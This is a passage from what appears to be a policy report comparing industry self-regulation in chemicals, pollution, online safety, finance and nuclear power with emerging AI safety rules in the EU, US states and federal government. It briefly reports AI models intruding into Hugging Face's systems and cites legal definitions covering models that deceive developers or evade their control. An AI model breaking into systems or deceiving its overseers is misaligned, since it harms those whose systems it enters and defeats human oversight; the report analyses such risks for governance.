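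Toxic emissions from the industry as a whole fell by almost half over the period, which the association could have credited to its code. But non-members accounted for most of the acceleration in improvement after 1990. Their yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped by drawing attention to non-members.

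The study's results could be skewed if members measured their emissions more carefully than other companies did, because members would then have looked dirtier by comparison than they were. This problem matters for any voluntary scheme. The study's statistical models also explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, handled the choice to join in another way. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, and looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. Suppose a company owns nine plants that make hazardous chemicals and a tenth that makes soap. The company may join because of the nine, which makes the soap plant a member whatever its own record. Comparing it with a soap plant whose sister plants gave their owner less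 reason to join is closer to an experiment.

This method also found that the programme did not reduce pollution and that members' plants had higher emissions. The method assumes that the nine plants affect the tenth only through membership, which could be wrong if, for example, one careless head office runs all ten.

The association began requiring outside certification in 2005. In preliminary results, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that emissions from members' plants then fell relative to those of other chemical plants, although they remained higher and the pace of their decline didn't change significantly. Outside checks may therefore have helped somewhat. Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo them, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024). The council also reports that its members have cut their sulphur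 emissions by 45% since 2017. As with the earlier halving of toxic emissions, members' data alone don't show how much the programme contributed.

The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) found that the programme made work accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital less likely. The code may have worked better on accidents than on emissions because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while the neighbours breathe most of the emissions. If so, a voluntary code can help companies do what already serves their interests, such as protecting model weights from thieves, but would do less about harms that fall mostly on other people.

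### When companies follow through

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines what distinguishes companies that keep their voluntary commitments from those that don't. It covers American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered lower fines to companies that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. A facility that used this offer was in effect promising to police itself, and government records showed whether its compliance then improved.

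Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the promises under an explicit threat of punishment. A company that volunteers under threat may mainly want the threat to go away, while one that expects frequent inspections has a lasting reason to behave. This is similar to the worry that companies regulate themselves to forestall government regulation.

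Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be a useful addition to government enforcement but can't replace it.

Neither the inspections nor the promises were randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence than the trial in Gujarat. Regulators may watch a facility closely for reasons that also affect how it behaves. A manager who reports a violation voluntarily may be more conscientious than one who reports one under threat.

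The violations that companies chose to report also tended to be small. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that they concerned paperwork more often, and emissions less often, than the violations the EPA detected through ordinary enforcement. The terms of the offer may partly explain this. According to the paper, a company couldn't get the reduction for a violation that had caused or might cause serious harm, which gave it little reason to report the worst cases. An AI regulator that wanted to hear about serious incidents would have to reward companies for reporting those too, perhaps by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself.

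### From emissions and defaults to catastrophes

In all of these industries, researchers could eventually count something, such as the particles leaving a chimney or the companies that failed to repay a loan. Nobody can count AI catastrophes in the same way. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe from its models at 1 in 1,000, when it is really 1 in 100. Five years without a catastrophe would be 99.5% likely if the developer were right and 95% likely if it were wrong, so we would learn almost nothing from them about which was true. With ten such developers, five years without a catastrophe would be 95% likely if all ten were right and 61% likely if all ten were wrong. That is still weak evidence, and a catastrophe would provide better evidence only after the harm was done.

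Catastrophic risk therefore has no equivalent to comparing predicted with actual defaults. But comparing two banks that lent to the same company didn't require a default, only two estimates of the same risk, one from a party with money at stake and one from a party without. A regulator could ask a developer and an independent team to assess the same model without seeing each other's answers. A single disagreement might be honest, but if the developer's figure was lower in nine cases out of ten, bias would be the more likely explanation, although collecting ten cases could take years.

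A company's internal documents could also be used to check its published risk claims, as interest rates were in the bank study. Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was more worrying than the sentence it published, and METR could see the difference without waiting for harm to occur.

The largest errors in the German data occurred where banks claimed that the risk was tiny. This is particularly worrying for AI because developers' most important safety claims are also claims that a risk is tiny. The shape of the capital formula caused some of those errors, and AI rules might not reproduce it. However, any capability threshold gives developers a similar incentive to get a result just below it, much as auditors in Gujarat had reason to report readings just below the limit.

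The findings on auditors apply to anything a second team can measure again. If an auditor reports that Heron's filter survived 100 hours of attacks, another team can attack it for 100 hours. It can also regrade the volunteers' plans, or check whether staff who left the company can still open the files containing the model's weights. Back-checks can't show that the filter would stop a determined terrorist, or that a doubling was the right threshold. Paying auditors for accuracy might make them neglect such questions, since nobody can score the answers.

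There are also far fewer AI developers than factories in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. If only three organisations can evaluate a frontier model, random assignment protects their independence less, because each will meet the same few clients again. An evaluator may also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. They thought that auditors in a concentrated market might guard their reputations more carefully, but noted that this hadn't kept financial reporting reliable in the United States. In every market they knew of, companies hired their own auditors, and the September accord also leaves that choice to the companies.

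The Responsible Care studies would be much harder to repeat for AI. They relied on a law that made companies publish their emissions whether or not they joined the program, and on hundreds of companies that stayed out. A shared AI framework might cover nearly every leading developer, leaving no comparison group. If incidents then fell, the cause might be the framework or simply better models.

Regulators could still count smaller events, such as intrusions during tests or successful attacks on a filter. These are useful warnings to the extent that they share causes with a potential catastrophe. But a developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more of them, as Anthropic did when it scanned its transcripts, so it might look worse than one that never searched. King and Lenox had the same worry about chemical companies that measured their emissions carefully. For the counts to be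 informative, a rule would have to specify how thoroughly every developer must search.

Short and Toffel's findings depend less on counting harm, because inspectors can check whether a company obeys a rule even if the disaster it is meant to prevent never happens. But the findings do depend on having inspectors. King and Lenox point out that the nuclear operators' institute, unlike the chemical association, was backed by a federal regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

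The finding about poor compliers is probably more serious for AI than it was for air pollution. If one factory in twenty ignores a code, the air may still get cleaner, but a single careless AI developer could cause a catastrophe even if members complied well on average. In Gujarat, the worst polluters improved the most, but the regulator there could cut off their electricity.

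## Case histories: rules drafted by industry under a government's eye

Gujarat's factories had to meet pollution limits written by others. When an industry writes its own limits, the regulator's power matters earlier, during drafting. There is little experimental or statistical evidence about that stage, so this section relies on the histories of particular codes. The closest precedent for what governments now ask of AI companies comes from Australia.

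### Australia's online safety codes

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 covers harmful online material, such as images of child sexual abuse. Parliament intended industry bodies to write the detailed rules, according to the office of the country's eSafety Commissioner. Under this form of co-regulation, the Commissioner asks trade associations for a code and registers it if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". A registered code binds foreign companies as well as Australian ones. If a draft falls short, the Act lets the Commissioner write a binding standard instead.

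On 11 April 2022, the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked for codes covering eight parts of the industry by 9 September. She later extended the deadline to 18 November (eSafety, *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*). In February 2023 she told the drafters what was wrong with their texts. Inman Grant (2023) warned the associations behind the messaging code that she intended to write a standard for any part of the industry whose code she rejected, and gave them until 9 March to respond. Ray (2023) was harsher in *eSafety Commissioner rejects industry draft online safety codes*, published by the charity ChildFund, saying that the drafts would have left Australian children with less protection than they already had.

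The associations submitted their final drafts on 31 March, almost a year after the first request. On 31 May, Inman Grant accepted five codes, for social media, app stores, hosting companies, internet providers and equipment makers. She rejected two and postponed a decision on the eighth, which covered search engines.

One of the rejected codes, drafted by six industry associations, covered websites, apps and file storage. eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) objects mainly to its omissions. The draft required only services in the highest risk category, such as pornography and "gore" sites, to look for known images of child abuse. It did not require this of storage services such as iCloud, Google Drive and OneDrive, although offenders use them to share such images, sometimes by passing around login details.

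The associations cited privacy and differences between services. eSafety replied that detection tools often compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of images specialists have already identified, without reviewing the file's content. Some of the main storage services already used such tools, so the duty was practicable for at least part of the industry, and less willing companies may have kept the draft from going further. An association that speaks for all its members will struggle to promise more than the most reluctant member accepts, and companies negotiating a shared AI framework could easily have the same problem.

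The draft also excused a storage service from enforcing its own policies if it considered itself unable to review the material that users reported. eSafety feared that companies would judge their ability by how their services currently worked and never redesign them. The clause let a storage company decide for itself whether it had to comply, much as the chief executive decides what Heron's 1.75 means.

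The other rejected code covered messaging, online games and dating sites. When eSafety announced the decisions, it said this code didn't require email providers or some partly encrypted messaging services to detect known abuse material.

The draft search code had a different fault. It didn't deal with generative AI, which search companies had recently announced they would build into their products. Inman Grant gave the associations four weeks to revise it. They submitted a new version on 6 July and another on 14 August, and she accepted the code on 8 September, according to eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for that code. Search companies must now take appropriate steps to keep child abuse material out of AI summaries, and must review the risks before adding a feature that significantly increases them. The revision took 100 days, which is good evidence that companies can update a rule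 quickly when a regulator is waiting to approve it.

Writing the two standards took much longer.

| | Commissioner's decision on the industry draft | Rules took effect | Time since the first request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five accepted codes | Accepted 31 May 2023 | 16 December 2023 | 20 months |
| Search code | Accepted 8 September 2023, after two revisions | 12 March 2024 | 23 months |
| Two standards replacing rejected codes | Rejected 31 May 2023 | 22 December 2024 | 32 months |

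Messaging and storage companies therefore had about a year longer without binding rules of this kind than the companies whose drafts had passed. This weakens the backstop, because a company that expects the regulator's standard to be no stricter than a code the regulator would have accepted can gain a year by submitting a bad draft. A law could remove that advantage by applying simple minimum rules from the day the regulator rejects a draft until the full standard is ready.

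The standards did close the main gaps. Storage services must enforce their policies and detect and remove known child abuse material, according to eSafety's *Fact sheet* (2024) on the first standard. They must also remove known terrorist material if they suspect that a user is storing it and more than one person is using the account. eSafety's *Fact sheet* (2024) on the messaging standard describes a similar duty to detect abuse material, and adds that services with more than a million monthly users must work on better ways to detect it.

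The Commissioner also made concessions. Neither standard requires a company to weaken end-to-end encryption. A messaging service can take other action if detection isn't "technically feasible or reasonably practicable", and it may consider its costs and business model when deciding what is practicable. So a regulator's text can also contain phrases that are open to interpretation, although here the regulator can challenge a company's reading of them in court.

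The standard for websites and storage also has two AI categories that the industry's draft lacked. Services that let people generate images without sufficient controls must stop their models from producing child abuse material and test the models regularly. Platforms where people share AI models must ban using the models to make this material and act against users who break the ban.

In July 2024, Inman Grant requested a second set of codes, this time to protect children from pornography and other unsuitable material. She again extended the deadline, from December to 28 February 2025, and gave the app stores another month (eSafety, 2025). eSafety reported that she accepted three codes first and sought further commitments on the rest. She registered the remaining six on 9 September 2025, and they took effect six months later, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*.

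This time she didn't have to write a standard. The associations may have conceded more because she had carried out her threat in the first round, but she also asked for different things in the second, so the two rounds are only loosely comparable. In both rounds, most of the codes were registered about 14 months after the first request. That is much longer than the September accord's four months, although the Australian associations had to agree on common rules.

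Companies that defy a direction to comply risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety (2025). In 2026, eSafety promised to act against systemic non-compliance with the second set of codes. It is much harder to tell whether the codes have reduced the amount of abuse material online. Reports of such material to the regulator almost quadrupled between early 2022 and early 2023, before any of the codes existed, so a later rise or fall in reports would be weak evidence of the codes' effect.

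Australia now seems to be moving away from industry drafting. On 25 November 2026 its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services, including AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harms and allows fines of up to 5% of global revenue. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reported that the opposition and the American ambassador warned it would lead to censorship. The September draft of the law, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would repeal the whole scheme of codes and standards a year after assent. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* also describes the duty as their eventual replacement.

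An independent review had recommended letting the Commissioner write mandatory codes herself. Companies that followed such a code could still be liable for breaking the wider duty. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026) supported the recommendation in principle, though it envisaged rules made by the government and scrutinised by parliament. These proposals don't prove that industry drafting failed, because the draft bill would also abolish the Commissioner's own standards, and the government wanted a law that could better accommodate changes in technology.

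### The European code on disinformation

The European Union started with much less leverage. In April 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked online platforms and advertisers for a code against disinformation, and they published one that September. The Commission could criticise the text but had no power to reject it or impose another. A panel of media organisations, fact-checkers, academics and consumer groups reviewed the draft and complained that it had no measurable objectives or means of enforcement. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed anyway, along with advertising associations, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later.

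The Commission's own assessment, published in September 2020, found that companies were applying the code unevenly across platforms and countries, lacked common definitions, and didn't report the data needed to check what they had done. The panel had more or less predicted these faults from the code's text two years earlier.

The Commission then issued guidance on what a better code should contain, while EU legislators were negotiating the Digital Services Act, a binding law on online platforms. The new code of June 2022 was far more detailed and required large platforms to report regularly against set indicators. Its 34 signatories included fact-checkers and civil society groups as well as companies. The approaching law probably helped, because the companies knew regulators would soon be able to take the code into account.

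But any company could still leave, as Twitter did in May 2023, some months after Elon Musk bought it. Those that stayed could choose which commitments to sign, and several large platforms dropped some of theirs before the code became part of the new legal regime. Google, for example, told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube.

Since July 2025 the text has been a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. Independent auditors must check whether the largest platforms keep their commitments, and following the code can help a platform show that it is meeting its legal duty to reduce risks. Membership is still voluntary, and breaking the code is not an offence in itself. Companies therefore have more reason both to keep their commitments and to make fewer of them.

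Companies that left the code still had to follow the law. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaking the Act's rules, including those on advertising records and researchers' access to data.

### FINRA and the power to close a broker

FINRA, which Hassabis proposed as the model for an AI body, is very different from a voluntary club because American brokers can't opt out of their industry's rules and keep trading. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered in 1939 under a law Congress passed in 1938. For decades brokers could stay out and answer directly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) instead, until Congress ended that option in 1983. NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

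The securities industry's association has drafted its rules over more than eighty years, so it has never had to write them all by a deadline. Much of its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act.

| Power or feature | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | The statute bars most brokers from doing business unless they belong to a registered association, and FINRA is in practice the only one they can join |
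| Public approval of rules | The statute requires FINRA to file its rules with the SEC, which must approve most of them in advance and can change or delete any of them |
| Fines, suspension and expulsion | The statute requires the association's rules to provide for these penalties and lets the SEC review them; FINRA's own guidelines suggest the amounts |
| Demands for documents and testimony | FINRA's own rules, approved by the SEC; it can punish members who refuse but has no power of subpoena |
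| More public than industry members on the board | FINRA's by-laws; the statute requires only that members have fair representation and that at least one director represent investors and the companies that issue securities |

A group of AI companies could copy the last two rows by contract. Compulsory membership, which the penalties depend on, would require an act of Congress. Expulsion from FINRA ends a broker's business, but a developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep selling the same models.

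Even with these powers, the industry's influence has sometimes weakened enforcement. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on the Nasdaq market, which NASD owned, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD had been slow to investigate and too open to the dealers' influence. It forced NASD to separate its regulatory work from the running of the market and to give outsiders more say.

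FINRA also failed to stop two of the largest American frauds, those of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. A committee of its board admitted in 2009 that staff had missed chances to investigate Stanford despite credible warnings. But the SEC missed both frauds too, and much of Madoff's scheme lay in an investment advisory business outside FINRA's authority, so these failures aren't clear evidence against self-regulation. A more persistent criticism concerns brokers with bad records. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that many advisers who lose their jobs after misconduct soon find work at another firm, and that past offenders are much more likely than other advisers to commit misconduct.

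Other critics think FINRA has too much power for a private body. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held, in a preliminary ruling, that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. A private body that can close a company may therefore need a public authority to review its decision first. A voluntary AI body might avoid this legal problem, but only because expelling a company would have little effect.

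### The nuclear operators' institute

Many researchers consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations the best American example of an industry policing itself, though it has no statute like FINRA's. The country's nuclear operators founded it in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its staff, many of them nuclear navy veterans, wrote standards with people from the plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission couldn't veto those standards, but it kept its own binding rules and could shut down any plant.

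Teams from the institute, including experienced staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years. They watch people at work, check documents and rate the plant. The institute keeps its reports confidential but shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives, who meet every year. The industry's mutual insurer requires plants to belong to the institute and charges higher premiums for bad ratings.

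*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) attributes the institute's success largely to operators' fear, after Three Mile Island, that another serious accident at any plant could finish the whole industry. This made a badly run plant every chief executive's problem, and the institute gave them a way to act on it. Rees also thought the institute built a shared professional culture, in which executives felt ashamed to come last in front of people whose opinion they valued.

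Peer pressure did not always work on its own. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the federal regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute later told the company's board that the recovery plan was inadequate, and the chairman and president soon left. Rees gave the regulator an important part in explaining why peer pressure worked, since executives paid attention to their peers partly because they knew the regulator would step in if they didn't.

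American plants became more reliable after 1979, but the regulator also tightened its rules and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the institute caused. Its secrecy makes its work even harder for outsiders to judge. Operators may be franker with inspectors who don't publish their findings, but people living near a plant can't see how it scored, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could withhold the institute's reports from a campaign group. Inspections by both the institute and the regulator failed to prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

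The comparison with AI is also weak because AI developers compete with one another. In the institute's early years, most of its members were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers and could often recover the cost of safety through regulated prices, so they lost little by showing visitors from other operators how they worked. AI developers guard their methods closely, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. They may fear a common disaster, as the nuclear industry did, but be unable to share much about their work.

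### What the stronger cases had in common

| | Who drafted the first text | How long it took | Who could reject it | What a company loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian codes | Trade associations | Nearly a year | The eSafety Commissioner | It can't leave, because the code binds its whole part of the industry |
| European code of 2018 | Platforms and advertisers | About five months | Nobody | Very little |
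| FINRA | The brokers' association | No single deadline | The SEC | The right to trade |
| Nuclear institute | Its staff and the operators | No public deadline | Nobody, but a regulator kept its own rules | Its insurance |

The European code of 2018 was the weakest of the four arrangements, and the only one that a company could ignore or leave with almost no consequences. In the other three, companies were under outside pressure to comply, because a public authority could act on its own when the industry's efforts fell short. Authorities sometimes did so, as at Peach Bottom, at Nasdaq and in Australia. This pressure didn't require a power to approve the rules, since the nuclear regulator had no such power over the institute's standards.

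FINRA and the nuclear institute also send inspectors into their members' premises. European signatories at first wrote their own reports and could omit any data they liked. Inspectors can still miss a great deal, as Stanford and Davis-Besse show, so using them is stronger evidence that a system is serious than that it is safe.

Speed seems to matter less than what happens after the first draft. The Europeans produced a text in five months, then spent four years finding its faults and replacing it. The Australian drafts of November 2022 were also poor, but Inman Grant could say so within three months and refuse the ones that didn't improve enough.

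Four cases chosen because they are well known can't prove that any of these features caused the better results. The features tend to appear together, so we can't separate the effect of inspections, for example, from that of a strong regulator. "Better" also means something different in each case. The Australian codes look good mainly because the regulator improved their text, while the nuclear institute's reputation is based on how plants performed.

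The companies' motivation could even explain both the rules they wrote and the results. Nuclear operators who already feared another accident may have accepted tough inspections for that reason, and might have become safer under a looser system too. Platforms with little wish to police disinformation may have written a weak code and then done little for the same reason. If so, giving reluctant AI companies an institute like the nuclear one would produce the inspections and ratings, but perhaps not the effort that made them useful.

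## Government-led AI standards as a comparison

Australia's online safety codes improved because a regulator refused the worst drafts. Several governments have gone further with AI and led the drafting themselves. The measures used to judge a company's plan also apply to these texts: how long the text took, whether it is specific enough that a breach would be clear, how many developers accepted it, what happens to developers that break it, and how much say the industry had over the wording. Government-led efforts have a clear advantage over company plans on enforcement, at least on paper, but their record on the other four measures is mixed.

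### The European code for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does so. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risk, but the Act leaves most of the details to a code of practice, which was due by 2 May 2025.

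The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, to write the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned about catastrophic risks from AI. Work began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, copyright holders, researchers and campaign groups. The chairs published three drafts, took comments on each, and finished on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late.

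The chairs took a little over nine months, about as long as the Seoul pledge gave companies to write their own frameworks. The companies produced separate texts with incompatible thresholds, while the chairs produced one text for everybody. The chairs could do this because they didn't need rivals to agree and could choose when two developers wanted different rules. This is a good reason to have a neutral drafter even if every company is acting in good faith.

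The code's safety chapter borrows heavily from company frameworks but is stricter than most of them. Every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. The chapter sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, the shortest being two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified ones.

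However, the code lets companies set their own thresholds. Heron's developer could still choose a doubling as its limit. It would have to add a safety margin for uncertainty, which would make it hard to treat a rough estimate of 1.75 as a pass, and it would have to send its reasoning to the AI Office. It might not have to tell the public much, because the code requires providers to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

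By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral never published the framework it had promised in Seoul, but the code requires it to write one for any model that poses systemic risk. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers didn't sign either.

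Refusing to sign the code matters less than refusing a voluntary pledge, because the Act still applies to companies that don't sign. Signing is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies. Meta, which refused to sign, has to show compliance by other means and can expect more questions.

The companies lobbied over the code, although they did not write it. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the large developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants could do little in meetings beyond typing questions and voting on them. By the third draft, large-scale discrimination had moved from the list of risks that companies must assess to a list they might consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested.

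It is hard to say whether lobbying caused that change. The chairs may have thought that other laws dealt with discrimination better. The companies also lost some arguments. Google had publicly objected to compulsory outside testing, for example, but a version of it survived. Critics could still make a precise complaint because they could compare drafts, which outsiders can rarely do with a company's own framework.

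Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a company, test its models, order it to withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not seem to have fined any company under these powers so far, but four months is too short to conclude much from that. The Commission took two years to fine X after opening its case under the Digital Services Act.

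Public authorities can also overlook risks, even without a commercial reason to do so, as the Hugging Face breach in July showed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that the breach would probably fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects, none of which the intruding models damaged. Legislators had written the definition for AI products, such as a medical device that injures a patient. The Commission has tried to cover cybersecurity incidents through its guidelines on AI models, which LawAI notes carry weight, but a company that wanted to keep a breach quiet could still argue that it didn't have to report it.

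### Slower work by standards bodies

The EU's technical standards have taken much longer than the code. These standards are meant to set out how makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, can comply with the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted special measures to have the main standards ready by late 2026, more than three years after the request.

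The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them by up to 16 months, partly because the standards weren't ready. An industry that dislikes a law could therefore benefit from slow standards without arguing against the law. There is no good evidence that companies slowed the work on purpose. The committees work by consensus, the subject is new, and much of the expert labour is unpaid, which could explain the delay.

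These committees are not independent of industry either. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half of the members of the joint AI committee worked for companies or consultancies. Unlike companies, few charities can afford to send staff to years of meetings. The process is only partly "government-led", since a government commissions the text but private experts write it. The Commission then assesses the result before it has legal effect.

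The American equivalent was quicker but has no legal force. In a law passed on 1 January 2021, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency known mainly for measurement, two years to write a risk management framework for AI. NIST asked for public comments in July 2021, published two full drafts in 2022, and released the framework on 26 January 2023, about three and a half weeks late. More than 240 organisations contributed to it.

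NIST's framework organises risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and suggests outcomes under each, such as clear lines of responsibility. NIST deliberately didn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so Heron's developer could follow the whole framework and still pick any threshold it liked. Leaving this open probably made it easier for hundreds of organisations to agree on the text, and it suits a document meant for banks and hospitals as well as AI developers. But it also means that nobody can show that a careless frontier developer has broken any specific part of the framework.

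Uptake of the framework is hard to measure because companies that use it don't have to register or report anything. Many companies, including frontier developers, cite it, but a citation shows little about what a company does differently as a result.

NIST and the European standards bodies spent years on texts that contain less about catastrophic risk than Anthropic's first policy did in 2023, partly because the texts had other purposes. The comparison also suggests that public standard-setting is slow mainly because everyone affected has to agree. The European chairs avoided needing that agreement by keeping the final decision for themselves.

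### California and New York: the company writes, the state enforces

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have restricted the use of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in an analysis by the California State Assembly, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

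SB 53 is enforced self-regulation. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework, and review it every year. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds, tests models, protects their weights and handles risks from its own internal use of models. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and it may not make materially false statements about whether it follows its framework. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

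Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude some cases that most people would call catastrophic. If six groups separately used the same model to make a nerve agent and each killed ten people, the 60 deaths would not come from a single incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an early federal draft dropped this condition.

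New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, now resembles California's law. The tougher version that the legislature passed in June would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. After lobbying by the technology industry, Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Although the government drafted both versions, the industry seems to have had a large effect on the result.

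| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who writes the framework | Each large developer | Each large developer |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator |

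Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's law would now make it illegal to sell Heron without the promised filter, but Heron's chief executive could still raise the threshold from double to triple after seeing the testers' results. The developer would only have to publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The law doesn't include the agency approval or the legal minimum that Braithwaite wanted.

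The law therefore punishes a company for breaking a strict promise but not for making a weak one. Companies have noticed, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a second framework alongside their main one. This lets a company keep its ambitious promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another.

An early dispute over SB 53 was also about loose wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as "high" in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that it had meant to require these only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties,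 doesn't seem to have brought a case. Companies have little reason to write clear frameworks if they can win such disputes by pointing to their own ambiguous wording.

Even a successful case might not change much. Heron's five-week delay would have cost its developer $50 million in sales, fifty times California's maximum penalty for one violation, which is a small sum for a company of this size. The law could still deter companies, because customers, staff and investors may care more about a court ruling than about the fine.

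The duty to report incidents also has gaps. FPF notes that the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident generally requires actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, but also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Nobody died or was injured when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so California could probably demand a report only if the models had used sufficiently dangerous deception.

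*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), raises a different objection, that SB 53 gives a regulator no emergency power to act if it learns from a company's reports that a catastrophe is about to happen. Such a power would be hard for one state to use well, because it requires experts who can tell a real emergency from a frightening test result. The missing power therefore supports ARI's view that the law is a poor model for Congress more than it shows that California was wrong to pass it.

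Despite these faults, SB 53 is a modest improvement on the Seoul pledge, which was voluntary. It requires every large developer to publish a framework and makes lying about that framework illegal. It took effect less than two years after California began its first attempt at such a law, which failed.

### The framework that nobody outside could read

The US government's attempt was the fastest. The Trump administration worked to remove AI rules in 2025, but changed course in the spring of 2026 after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks.

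*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) sets out the terms of the US order. The Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security were to lead work on classified tests to identify which models were powerful enough at hacking to be "covered". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework giving the government and selected "trusted partners" access to a covered model up to 30 days before its public release. The order specified that none of this authorised compulsory licensing. It was already a retreat from an earlier draft, which had a much longer review period, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). A separate order to create a self-regulatory organisation stalled.

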